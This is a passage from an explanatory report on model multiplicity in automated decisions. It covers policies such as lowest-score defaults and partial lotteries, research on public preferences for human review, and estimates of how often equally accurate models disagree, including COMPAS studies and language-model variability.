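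But there were many scoring systems to choose from. Singh and Castillo collected 78 that were within one percentage point of the best on the training data and had similar error rates for people of different ages, sexes and nationalities. The points for each fact varied considerably, yet all 78 systems agreed on nearly 70% of the test cases, and any two agreed on 91% on average. They disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have excluded systems that would have disagreed more.

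For the other 30% or so, publishing one of the 78 rules would solve only part of the problem. An inmate could see why she had a high score, but not why the prison chose that rule over one that would have given her a low score. The applicant in the lending example is in the same position if an equally accurate rule gives no point for a new job. Under that rule, she would have 2 points and get the loan. Publication lets people see the arbitrary choice and object to it, but the institution still has to decide how to treat the people whose scores depend on which rule it chooses.

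### The lowest-risk policy

Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 scoring systems produces. The prison would then class someone as a likely reoffender only if all 78 did. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant.

Compared with the single scoring system, the policy cuts false positives from 43.0% to 27.8% and raises false negatives from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy hardly changes, because it gives the two rates equal weight. But the fall in false positives affects more people, since most of those released do not reoffend. Out of 1,000 people with the test group's reoffending rate, 290 would reoffend and 710 would not. The policy would wrongly label 108 fewer people as reoffenders (197 instead of 305) and miss 41 more actual reoffenders (90 instead of 49). On these figures, it does less total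 harm if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling somebody. Someone thinking of violent crime might well put the ratio higher.

Singh and Castillo call the policy a "built-in appeal". Inmates and prison staff usually can't see the formula behind a risk score, and an inmate can't search for an equally good model that would have treated her better. Under the policy, that search is automatic, and she receives what a successful objection would have won. Each score still comes from one readable scoring system, so staff can explain it more easily than a score from an ensemble. Resolving doubt when the score is calculated may also protect inmates better than leaving it to staff. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors opposed parole by quoting high RisCanvi scores even though evaluation teams had already lowered them.

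However, the appeal covers only one kind of complaint. If an inmate's file contains a disciplinary offence she did not commit, all 78 systems use the same false entry, and even the lowest score may be too high, so she still needs somebody who can correct the record.

The policy also lets a single dissenting model decide the outcome. A vote of 77–1 that an inmate will reoffend produces the same result as a vote of 1–77. Adding a model to the pool can lower an inmate's score but never raise it, so the policy becomes more lenient as the developer searches longer or accepts a wider margin. An institution that adopts it should fix the margin and the search method in advance, or apply the favourable default only when a stated share of the models disagree.

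The test results do not show how much of the benefit comes from consulting many models. Unlike the single system, the 78 systems had gone through a search for equal error rates. They were also trained on records in which about 55% of people reoffended, compared with 29% in the test, because researchers can't confirm that someone has stayed out of prison until five years have passed. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this helps explain the policy's success. Models trained on such records may overestimate risk, and almost any policy that lowers scores would then correct some of the error. Singh and Castillo found that the policy had higher balanced accuracy than an ensemble or a random choice among the models, but a single scoring system with a higher threshold might have produced much the same trade-off.

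A favourable default is accurate only when most disputed cases turn out well. The four lending models from the introduction show how much this can vary. Models B and C disagreed about 50 borrowers, all of whom repaid, so lending to all of them would have been correct. Models A and D also disagreed about 50 borrowers, and a favourable default would have approved loans that none of them repaid. An institution can check how disputed cases turned out in the past before it adopts a favourable default.

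Even an accurate default moves risk to other people. The lowest-risk policy spares inmates but somewhat raises other people's risk of becoming victims of crime, and a lender that approves every disputed loan may recover its losses by charging other borrowers more. Singh and Castillo defend their policy for punitive decisions, where a false alarm harms the person being judged. They do not claim it suits every decision, and they want researchers to test it with the staff who would use the scores.

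### Lotteries for scarce places

A favourable default can't work when places are limited. Suppose a training scheme has 100 places. Every good model puts the same 80 applicants in its top 100, and another 60 make the top 100 in some models but not in others. Giving all 60 the benefit of the doubt would require 140 places. The scheme could instead admit the 80 and hold a lottery among the 60 for the remaining 20.

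Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires such a lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason why fairness requires giving a person some good. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. A hospital that always picks the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although her claim is almost as strong. In Broome's view, a lottery gives her the next best thing to the kidney, which is a chance of getting it. He would give people with stronger claims a better chance, while still giving some chance to people with weaker ones.

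The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can itself be very unfair when some people's claims are much stronger than others'. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to a patient with a 99% chance of survival who loses the draw to one with a 1% chance. They respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the strongest candidates and allocates the rest by lot among people near the cut-off.

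Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss records from 2003, imagining a programme with room for a quarter of the unemployed people in the data. The programme aimed to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. About 44% of the people in the records were out of work that long, compared with 63.3% of those the models ranked highest. They then gave half the places to the top eighth and allocated the other half by lottery among the quarter of people closest to the cut-off. The share among those selected fell by only 0.8 percentage points, because the models could barely distinguish between people near the cut-off.

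Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the records and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. They drew lots for the remaining places among people whom only some models had chosen, with each person's chance in each draw proportional to the number of models that chose them. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places among 15% of the people, and the share of places going to people who needed help fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off, it fell to 63.7%. In this test, selecting people for the lottery by model disagreement therefore did slightly less harm than selecting them by closeness to the cut-off.

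Lotteries also address Creel and Hellman's worry about applicants whom the same software rejects everywhere. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, a partial lottery reduced the expected quality of selections by 2%, but more than 20% fewer people were rejected everywhere when there were at least three institutions. They do not think inconsistent human reviewers are an adequate substitute, because prejudiced reviewers may keep giving the bad outcomes to the same groups, whereas a lottery spreads them according to known odds.

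A lottery gives the losers no reason why others won, and survey respondents liked random choice least of all the methods Meyer and colleagues offered. The training scheme can tell applicants that it had 20 places for 60 people it could not separate. That explanation may be more truthful than citing a tiny difference in score, but it doesn't tell them what to improve. A lottery is also wrong for some decisions, even when the cases are close. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant is not competing with other defendants for a limited good and is entitled to a judgement on her own case.

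A lottery based on models also can't help people whom every model underrates. Jain and Creel (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue from a study of healthcare that bias in society can make all the good models classify some qualified people as risky. These people never enter the draw because the models all give the same result for them. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which would include these people unless the standard has the same bias.

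## How firm the preference for people is

The four positions differ on how firmly people want a human to decide, how many predictions are ambiguous, how much money and time human review takes, and whether reviewers improve the decisions they receive. The preference comes first because it determines how much review an organisation would have to provide. A bank employee needs a few seconds per application if customers only want someone to approve each result, but may need half an hour if they want someone to reconsider the whole file.

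*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. On average, people considered automated decisions about jobs less fair than human ones, trusted them less, and found employers that used them less attractive. The reaction varied with whether people had any part in the process and whether the algorithm decided alone or only advised a human. Most of the studies asked people to imagine a situation, such as a job application, so they measured opinions more than behaviour.

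According to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 measured effects, people favour AI only when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favour the human. By this account, a customer might be happy for software to detect fraud on her card but want a person to hear why she fell behind on her mortgage.

### A brief look by a judge

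Chen and colleagues tested how much human involvement it takes to make an automated decision seem fair. In the two experiments of *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, 7,651 people judged decisions on sentencing, bail or arbitration. Either a judge decided, an algorithm decided, or a judge decided after considering the algorithm's recommendation. Chen and colleagues also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. They measured procedural fairness, meaning whether a decision was made fairly, whatever its outcome.

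On average, even a brief review by a judge closed the gap in perceived fairness between the algorithm and the judge. The gap closed completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

One possible explanation is that a judge reassures people less if they expect judges to be prejudiced. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes a study of traffic policing by Miller and Keiser that gives this some support. Black participants in that study preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police had too few Black officers.

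Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Suppose a court's algorithm overstates the risk that defendants from one neighbourhood will reoffend, and a judge spends a minute on each recommendation and approves nearly all of them. The public might consider this process as fair as a careful hearing, even though the judge's review changed almost nothing about who went to jail. The court would then have no public pressure to repair the algorithm or give the judge more time.

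Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment had slightly different results on how much scrutiny people want. They asked 1,598 participants about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. In one version, an official used the machine's prediction only as additional information. In another, the official usually followed it. Participants considered the first arrangement the fairest, ahead of an official working without a machine. They rated the second as fair as the unaided official, and a machine deciding alone as the least fair.

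Participants again rated light review as highly as an ordinary human decision, but in this experiment they rated closer human involvement higher still. They seemed to prefer it partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they rated the machine alone so poorly, which suggests that they also objected to having no human involved at all.

Both experiments describe the review to participants. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) told people even less about it. They surveyed 3,930 people from a random sample of the German population about decisions by banks, employers, prisons and employment agencies. In the mixed version, respondents read that a program made a recommendation and an employee made the final decision. The example in the paper doesn't indicate how long the employee would spend or how often she would disagree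 with the program.

Respondents still considered this arrangement fairer than the algorithm alone and about as fair as a mainly human decision, though for banks they considered it fairer than the mainly human one. They objected to full automation most strongly in decisions about jobs and early release from prison. The survey did not test a purely human decision, because the person in the mainly human version also used information from a computer.

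In the holiday-rental experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, respondents viewed the decision-maker more favorably when a civil servant was involved, but the type of model and the source of its data made no difference. People respond readily to who makes a decision, perhaps because that is easiest to picture. They may know too little about models or review procedures to judge their quality.

### Reasons and outcomes

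An institution can also make an automated decision seem fairer by explaining it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three public decisions: whether an asylum seeker could move nearer to his sister, whether a mother could have a bilingual daycare place, and whether a business psychology graduate could enter a psychology master's course. Either a human or a machine decided, and each participant saw one of five levels of explanation. If the university refused the student for having too few psychology credits, for example, the five levels might read as follows.

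| Explanation | What the student might read |
|---|---|
| None | The university has refused your application. |
| Formal statement | It did so under the applicable regulations. |
| General rule | The course requires a minimum number of psychology credits. |
| Rule and cause | The course requires this minimum, and you have too few credits. |
| Rule and alternative | The course requires this minimum, and with ten more credits you would have qualified. |

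Explanations that dealt with the individual case raised fairness ratings for both humans and machines, compared with a general explanation or none. They helped the machine more, which narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases effectively closed it. The earlier experiments on robot judges by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that clear reasoning helped both kinds of judge about equally. The studies agree that reasons help automated decisions, but differ on whether they help them more than human ones.

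The researchers wrote these explanations using simple criteria. A university with a published rule could produce similar ones automatically for thousands of applicants, but a university with a complex model might produce explanations that sound just as good and do not accurately describe how the model reached its result. Participants had no way to tell the difference, so giving reasons carries much the same risk as nominal review.

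Whether people win or lose also affects how they see the decision-maker. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 participants, mostly about decisions at work. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI system would resolve. Later experiments involved working adults in the United States and an international sample. Participants saw favourable decisions as fairer than unfavourable ones, whoever made them. But when the decision was unfavourable, they considered the AI fairer than the human and reacted less negatively to its decision.

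Choi and Chao trace this to a belief that AI has no emotions. An intern who loses a dispute may suspect that the manager dislikes her, but she is less likely to suspect that of a computer. The advantage shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased. Learning that an equally good model would have decided the other way might have a similar effect, though the researchers did not test this.

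This result counts against the claim that people always want a human, because those who receive bad news are the most likely to ask for a review. But an intern's manager differs greatly from a reviewer at a bank, who has never met the applicant and has no obvious reason to dislike her. The result shows that people value impartiality and do not automatically assume that a human will be impartial. Choi and Chao also cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. Among Americans who considered racial and ethnic discrimination a problem in hiring and performance reviews, 54% expected AI to make matters fairer and 13% expected it to make them worse.

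### Choices with money at stake

In most of these studies, participants lost nothing by saying they wanted a human. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, instead had people choose a decision-maker whose decision would affect their pay. They recruited 212 people, almost all students, from a pool in Hamburg. A few acted as human decision-makers, and the other 192 earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a short intelligence test.

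The researchers then put the players in pairs and let each player choose whether a human or an algorithm would divide the pair's tokens. The human was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee and was asked to decide fairly. The algorithm used a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany, who had said what they considered a fair division. If 76% of them would leave one player with all the tokens from the counting task, the algorithm did so with a probability of 76%. When two players chose differently, the researchers followed one of their choices at random.

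Each player chose six times, with a different partner each time, and picked the algorithm in about 64% of cases. But after seeing the results, players were slightly more satisfied with the human decisions, even when the researchers accounted for how the tokens were divided. An organisation choosing between the two would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it looked only at people's choices beforehand or only at their satisfaction afterwards.

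Satisfaction fell most when a division followed no consistent idea of fairness, which happened in 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'. The algorithm handled each kind of token separately, so it could let one player keep her winnings from a coin toss but split what she had earned by counting. Each choice was popular with some of the people surveyed, but someone who believes in rewarding effort would do the reverse, and someone who believes in equality would split both.

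Chugunova and Luhan also tested whether players chose the algorithm because they feared a biased human. They had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, and told some players which one their partner and the human decision-maker had picked. In earlier experiments, such trivial similarities made people favour members of their own group. Yet players chose the algorithm at almost the same rate whether the human shared their taste or their partner's. A preference for a painting may be too weak a substitute for the prejudice people fear in a court or a job interview.

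Players may instead have been choosing between two forms of human judgement, and preferred that of several hundred people to that of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan found that players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which is some evidence against this explanation. The stakes were also low, since players earned an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes. The experiment shows that a preference for humans is not universal, but it is weak evidence of what people would choose when facing jail or the loss of a home.

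More people may accept algorithms when the practical benefits are clear. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, survey respondents chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time. Cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices, while access to sensitive data did not. This fits the survey by Meyer and colleagues, in which respondents generally preferred options that cost nothing extra.

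### What job seekers want from a review

A survey can come closer to a real decision by making people choose between complete systems, each with good and bad features. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems that might evaluate them. The researchers set each system's features at random, including how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejected, which let them calculate how much each feature raised the probability of a system being chosen.

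| Feature | Increase in the probability of choosing the system |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, compared with AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, compared with AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human reconsiders the case after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
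| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

On average, having a human make the decision affected choices about as much as cutting the error rate from 30% to 10%, which would reduce wrongful rejections from 300 to 100 per 1,000 qualified applicants. These averages combine people with strong and weak preferences, so they don't show that any particular applicant would accept 200 more wrongful rejections in return for a human. Wang and colleagues caution against treating them as an exchange rate.

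The two forms of human involvement differ a great deal in practice. If the AI only makes suggestions, a human can look at the applications it would reject, but if it screens applicants first, the human sees only those who pass. An employer with 1,000 applications might then have someone read 50, leaving the other 950 applicants with no human review. Yet respondents preferred the first arrangement by only three percentage points, and the difference did not grow when the AI made more mistakes. Like the participants who accepted a judge's brief review, they seemed to care much more about whether a human decided than about whether the human would look at a case like theirs.

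Wang and colleagues also tested whether people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, and found that its effect on their choices hardly changed with the system's error rate. The test was precise enough to make a change of more than three percentage points in either direction unlikely. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should matter much more to them when the system makes more mistakes. For example, if reviewers reverse half of all wrongful rejections, an appeal process would save up to 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and up to 15 at a 30% error rate. The effect of offering a human from the start was similarly stable.

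One explanation is that people value the right to object as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people found a procedure fairer when they had a say, even if it was too late to change the decision. But respondents did not know how well the appeals worked. They may have assumed that an employer with a very inaccurate system would handle appeals just as badly, or that an employer who offered appeals had a better system than the stated error rate implied. The result is evidence against the idea that people simply want mistakes corrected, but it does not show that they are indifferent to correction.

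People may also want some control over a decision. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. A little control may satisfy people nearly as well as a lot. The participants were using the algorithm rather than being judged by it, but the finding fits the value that job seekers placed on an appeal.

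The same may be true of the person who hears an appeal. Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues studied reviews of refused loans in *What's the appeal?* (2022). According to Wang and colleagues' summary, rejected borrowers cared more about the type of review and its speed than about who carried it out. A bank that offered every borrower a human reviewer but took two months to respond could disappoint people who had asked for one. The hiring experiment could not show how long applicants would wait for a human or what they would pay, because all the features were free and immediate.

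A steady flow of applications also would not show that people accepted the use of AI in hiring, because someone who needs a job may have to use a system she considers unfair. On a five-point scale, respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on average, and the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply.

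### Which parts of the preference take up a person's time

People who ask for a human seem to want several things, which take very different amounts of staff time. Having a named official with the final say takes the least. Evidence from courts and hiring suggests that this accounts for much of the gain in perceived fairness, and the official can choose how long to spend on each case. Reviewing 1,000 cases would take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each, but 333 hours at 20 minutes each.

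Giving applicants reasons need not take much longer if a computer can generate them from a readable rule. Somebody has to write the rule and check the explanations, but that work does not grow with every applicant. A person needs to explain individual cases mainly when the rule is vague or does not fit the applicant's circumstances.

Job seekers valued fewer errors about as much as having a person make the decision. Better data or a better model might reduce errors without a person's involvement, and they would presumably be content with that. Human review satisfies the preference for fewer errors only where the reviewer is more accurate than the model.

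A real second look takes a person's time, because somebody has to read the file again and perhaps speak to the applicant. But the right to one can be valuable to everyone even if only some use it. If 50 of 1,000 applicants appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, reviewers need about 17 hours. They would need more if the institution made appeals easier or refused more people.

The preference for people is therefore fairly widespread but flexible, and those who hold it often don't demand a thorough review of every disputed case. But most of the evidence comes from people imagining a decision or judging someone else's. A defendant who learns that a judge spent 30 seconds on her file may react differently from a survey participant who reads about it. She would also have good grounds for complaint if a longer look would have changed the result, even if other people considered the procedure fair.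 Surveys can show an institution whether people want a human involved, but to decide how long a reviewer needs, it has to test how many mistakes reviewers catch in the time they have.

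## How many predictions are ambiguous

The time a review takes matters less if few cases need one. Estimates of how many predictions are ambiguous range from a few per cent to more than half, so an institution that relied on the wrong estimate could hire ten times too many reviewers, or far too few. The estimates differ largely because researchers count different things.

### Estimates from the COMPAS data

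Many researchers have used the COMPAS data on American defendants, which makes their results easier to compare. The 44% that Marx and his co-authors reported in 2019 covers linear models, which add up weighted facts. They used integer programming, an exact optimisation method, rather than a sample of models to find out whether any linear model within one percentage point of the best would change a defendant's prediction.

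Meyer and colleagues report this figure alongside one of 69.4% for decision trees. The second figure appears to come from Cooper and colleagues, who do not require each model to be nearly as accurate as the best, and it may measure how often their method abstains. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that switching from linear models to decision trees makes another quarter of predictions ambiguous.

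Cooper and colleagues' 2023 results for random forests, each of which combines many decision trees, are easier to interpret. They trained 101 forests on resampled COMPAS records. About half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the forests split almost evenly.

Researchers have also tried other types of model on COMPAS. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) examined rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) compared 100 neural networks, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* compared small decision trees.

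| Models | Accuracy required | What counts | Share of COMPAS cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linear models | Error within 1 point of the best | One model disagrees | 44% |
| Rule lists | Error within 1 point of the reference model | One model disagrees | 29% |
| 100 neural networks | Test loss within 0.05 | One model disagrees | 38% |
| 500 decision trees | Within a set margin of the best | One model disagrees | 48% |
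| Over 2 million decision trees | Within a set margin of the best | One model disagrees | 52% |
| 101 random forests | None | At least 19 models disagree | About 50% |
| 101 random forests | None | Nearly even split | Nearly 25% |

The random forests show the most disagreement, because half of the defendants meet a much stricter test than a single dissenting model, and the share would be higher under that looser test. But most of these defendants have a clear majority of models on one side. Only the quarter with a nearly even split have a prediction close to a coin toss.

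### Why the estimates differ

If a single disagreeing model is enough to make a prediction ambiguous, the share of ambiguous predictions depends on how many models the researchers try. Suppose 99% of good models would approve an applicant. The chance of finding at least one that would reject her is about 10% with ten models, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. On COMPAS, however, going from 500 trees to more than two million raised the ambiguous share by only four percentage points, which suggests that few defendants' predictions were ambiguous only because very rare models disagreed.

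For rule lists, the ambiguous share also rose with the accuracy margin. So did the largest share of predictions that a single rival could change, which was 11% at a margin of one point. This largest share also depends on the starting model. The researchers noted that searching all the good rule lists could turn up one whose predictions differ less from those of its rivals. A lender could use the same search to choose among equally accurate models.

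The type of model matters too. With a one-point margin, 44% of predictions were ambiguous among linear models and 29% among rule lists, although the studies may also have prepared the data differently. Within one type of model, the source of randomness also matters. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports tests in which researchers trained sets of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing the networks' random starting weights often caused more disagreement than changing the order of the training data, so a developer who only reshuffled the training records could miss many ambiguous cases.

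Small datasets usually produce more disagreement because each record has more influence on the model, as happened with German Credit in Black and colleagues' tests. Cooper and colleagues suspected that small datasets were distorting research on fairness, so they built much larger ones from US mortgage applications, including 244,107 from New York in 2017. Their simple ensemble still abstained often on the New York data, so more records evidently don't remove disagreement when the outcome is hard to predict from the recorded facts.

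COMPAS is a difficult dataset in this respect. The neural networks in *Rashomon Capacity* often scored both outcomes similarly for most people, so a small change could reverse the prediction. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) measured how easily errors in the training records could cause reversals. Its method could prove that 94.5% of predictions on a dataset about drug use would stay the same if up to one in 500 recorded outcomes were wrong, compared with 70.2% on Adult and 47.8% on COMPAS. Some of the remaining predictions might also be stable, so at most 52.2% of the COMPAS predictions could change. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, most people in Adult also had a self-consistency above 0.9. An institution whose applicants are easier to tell apart than COMPAS defendants would probably have fewer ambiguous cases.

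The share of predictions counted as ambiguous can rise to almost 100% if researchers compare risk scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which models' scores differed by more than 10% for between 82% and 100% of people in three datasets. Many of those differences would not change a decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* notes that how large a difference matters depends on the use, and may not be the same for a doctor as for a court. It also points out that if a system abstained on every conflicting case, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguous share. If an institution planned to send all those cases to people, its definition of ambiguity would determine how many reviewers it needed.

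### How accuracy limits disagreement

Marx and his co-authors proved that two models that are each wrong about a share e of people can disagree about at most 2e. Suppose e is 20% and there are 1,000 people, so each model makes 200 mistakes. If the models are never wrong about the same person, they disagree about 400 people, or 40%. If they are both wrong about 150 people, each makes 50 mistakes that the other doesn't, and they disagree about 100 people, or 10%. In general, they disagree about 2(e − s), where s is the share of people both get wrong.

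*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* extends this limit to any number of models. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, each wrong model disagrees with each right one, which gives r(K − r) disagreeing pairs. The average number of disagreeing pairs is highest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. With ten models that are each wrong 20% of the time, an even spread means two wrong models per person, so 2 × 8 = 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, or about 36%. As the number of models grows, the limit approaches 2e(1 − e), where e is the models' error rate, which is 32% here.

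Real models can disagree much less than the limit allows. On average, any two of the 78 scoring systems for Catalan prisons disagreed on 9% of cases. If they were wrong as often as the single scoring system in the same study, which erred on about 35% of cases, the limit would have been about 46%. They disagreed so little because they mostly made mistakes about the same people, which made their predictions less arbitrary but no more accurate.

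Pairs of models can also disagree much less often than the share of ambiguous predictions suggests. Suppose five models are each wrong about a different fifth of the applicants. Every prediction is then ambiguous, because one model always disagrees with the other four, but any two models disagree about only 40% of applicants. A lender that treated every ambiguous prediction as undecided would send every application to a person, even though a majority vote of the five models would get them all right.

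### A measure for the EU AI Act

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, published in June 2026, proposes a measure that distinguishes a single model disagreeing from an even split. A person's conflict ratio is the share of good models that disagree with the majority about her, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. If 92 of 100 models would approve her loan and eight would refuse it, her conflict ratio is 0.08. The δ-ambiguity of a dataset is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level, δ. With δ at 0, a person is counted if even one model disagrees with the majority, and with δ at 0.4, she is counted only if more than 40% of the models do.

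The researchers suggest that these measures could help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in education and employment. The Act requires a system's provider (the company that develops it) to document the system's accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall. The researchers therefore propose that providers supply a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case. An employer using the system could then involve a person in the most disputed cases.

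The Act probably doesn't require this. Its wording covers specific persons "or groups of persons", so a provider might argue that it only has to report accuracy by age or sex. The researchers accept that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the specific persons, and that their advice to organisations using these systems goes beyond the Act's current requirements. They expect technical standards to settle how providers must measure performance. The rules for high-risk systems will start later than planned, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

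The researchers also showed that the measure can be calculated with little computation. They created artificial data in which half of the cases were easy to classify and the other half were impossible, because people with similar facts were evenly split between yes and no outcomes. A good method should give the impossible cases a conflict ratio of 0.5. When the researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, the trees were too similar and greatly understated the conflict. But only 200 trees, each trained on 800 cases drawn at random from the same 8,000, came close to 0.5.

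A similar pattern appeared in US census survey data on 1.7 million people, where decision trees predicted who had a job. Each of several methods was used to train 253 trees, and the trees disagreed least when they were all trained on the same records. Resampling worked well, and even found more cases where the trees strongly disagreed than giving each tree completely new records. That could be an overestimate, since the resampled trees had fewer records and models trained on less data tend to vary more. An institution that resamples should therefore keep the samples close to the size it uses for its real model.

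The artificial data also show why the best model's score is an unreliable benchmark. On average, no model could classify more than 75% of those cases correctly, which is all of the easy half and half of the impossible half. Yet the best tree scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test cases, so about three percentage points were luck. Accepting only trees within one point of that score would have excluded trees as good as any could be. The researchers avoided this with a ten-point margin, but a margin that wide can let in clearly worse models. Testing on more cases, where an institution has them, is a better solution because it reduces the role of luck.

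A high conflict ratio shows that good models disagree about a person, but a ratio of zero may only mean that the developer tried too few kinds of model.

### Decisions by language models

When an institution fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on examples of the institution's own task, the result also depends partly on random choices. Banerjee and colleagues studied this in September 2026 in models fine-tuned to classify records in tables and in models for language tasks. They found that equally good versions could give different answers in individual cases, and even two small ensembles built in the same way could give opposite answers in a borderline case.

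Even a single language model can give conflicting answers about the same case. It usually picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so it may recommend a job applicant on one run and reject her on the next. Rewording the instructions can also reverse the decision, and there is often no reason to prefer one wording to another.

Suppose a social media company uses a language model to moderate posts, and the model would remove a certain post on 80% of runs. Two runs would then give the same decision on that post 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The company could make the decisions much more repeatable by setting the model to always pick the most probable word. But this only hides the disagreement, as keeping one random seed does, and different instructions might still reverse the decision. To measure the disagreement, the company would have to run the same posts several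 times under several wordings of the instructions, check that the wordings are about equally accurate, and calculate the conflict ratio across all the runs.

Switching to another language model can also change an institution's decisions. The six models in *InsClaimBench* were right about whether to pay an insurance claim in 74% to 80% of cases. The least accurate model was wrong about 26% of claims and the most accurate about 20%, so the two disagreed on at least 6% of claims and possibly as many as 46%. An insurer can't tell from accuracy alone whether switching models would change a few decisions or nearly half of them.

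### Whether better models reduce the ambiguous share

More accurate models can disagree on fewer cases. If two models' error rates each fall from 20% to 5%, the maximum share of cases on which they can disagree falls from 40% to 10%. But many outcomes depend on events that nobody can know in advance, such as a borrower losing her job, so an institution can't always reduce error rates this far.

The ambiguous share can still fall a lot without much improvement in accuracy. Suppose applicants' true risks of default are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a lender refuses anyone above 50%. If good models' estimates can be off by up to ten percentage points either way, their predictions may differ for anyone with a true risk between 40% and 60%, which is a fifth of applicants. If more data reduces that error to two points, the ambiguous share falls to 4%. But even a lender that knew every applicant's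 exact risk would be wrong about 25% of them, because people with a 30% risk sometimes default and people with a 70% risk sometimes repay.

On the employment data, the decision trees' accuracy had already stopped improving with a sample of 7,000 people, although records on 1.7 million were available. The best tree correctly predicted 77.6% of cases, and more records of the same kind would have done little to reduce the remaining errors.

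Haghighat and colleagues correct the less accurate of two models, which requires enough past cases to show which one that is. Suppose again that two models give a group of applicants a 30% and a 55% risk of default, and that 45% of similar borrowers defaulted. If that rate comes from only 20 borrowers, its typical sampling error is 11 percentage points, so either model could be right. With 400 borrowers, the typical error would be 2.5 points, and the same rate would show that both models were wrong. A large bank may have that many past cases for each kind of dispute, but a small charity that awards grants probably does not.

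### What to measure before promising review

An institution has to test its own models on its own recent cases to find what share of its predictions are ambiguous, because its applicants, records and threshold differ from those in COMPAS or any other public dataset. For example, a lender could train 200 models on resampled records with varied settings, keep those within a chosen margin of the best, and apply them to last year's 10,000 applications. It might find the following.

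| Share of models in the minority | Applications | Majority prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | 6% |
| Up to 20% | 3,000 | 15% |
| More than 20%, up to 40% | 1,000 | 35% |
| More than 40% | 500 | 47% |

The lender would have to review 4,500 applications if it promised to review every ambiguous prediction, but only 500 if it limited reviews to cases where more than 40% of the models dissent. Both promises might sound the same to an applicant, so the lender should publish the level of disagreement that leads to a review. It should also report the margin and how it varied the models, since changing either could move applications from one row to another.

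Reviewers could do the most good by reading the most disputed applications, where errors are more concentrated. In this example, the 5,500 undisputed applications include more wrong predictions (330) than the 500 most disputed ones (235), but reviewers would have to read about 17 undisputed files to find one error, compared with about two of the most disputed files. Appeals or random checks may find the errors on which all the models agree with less work.

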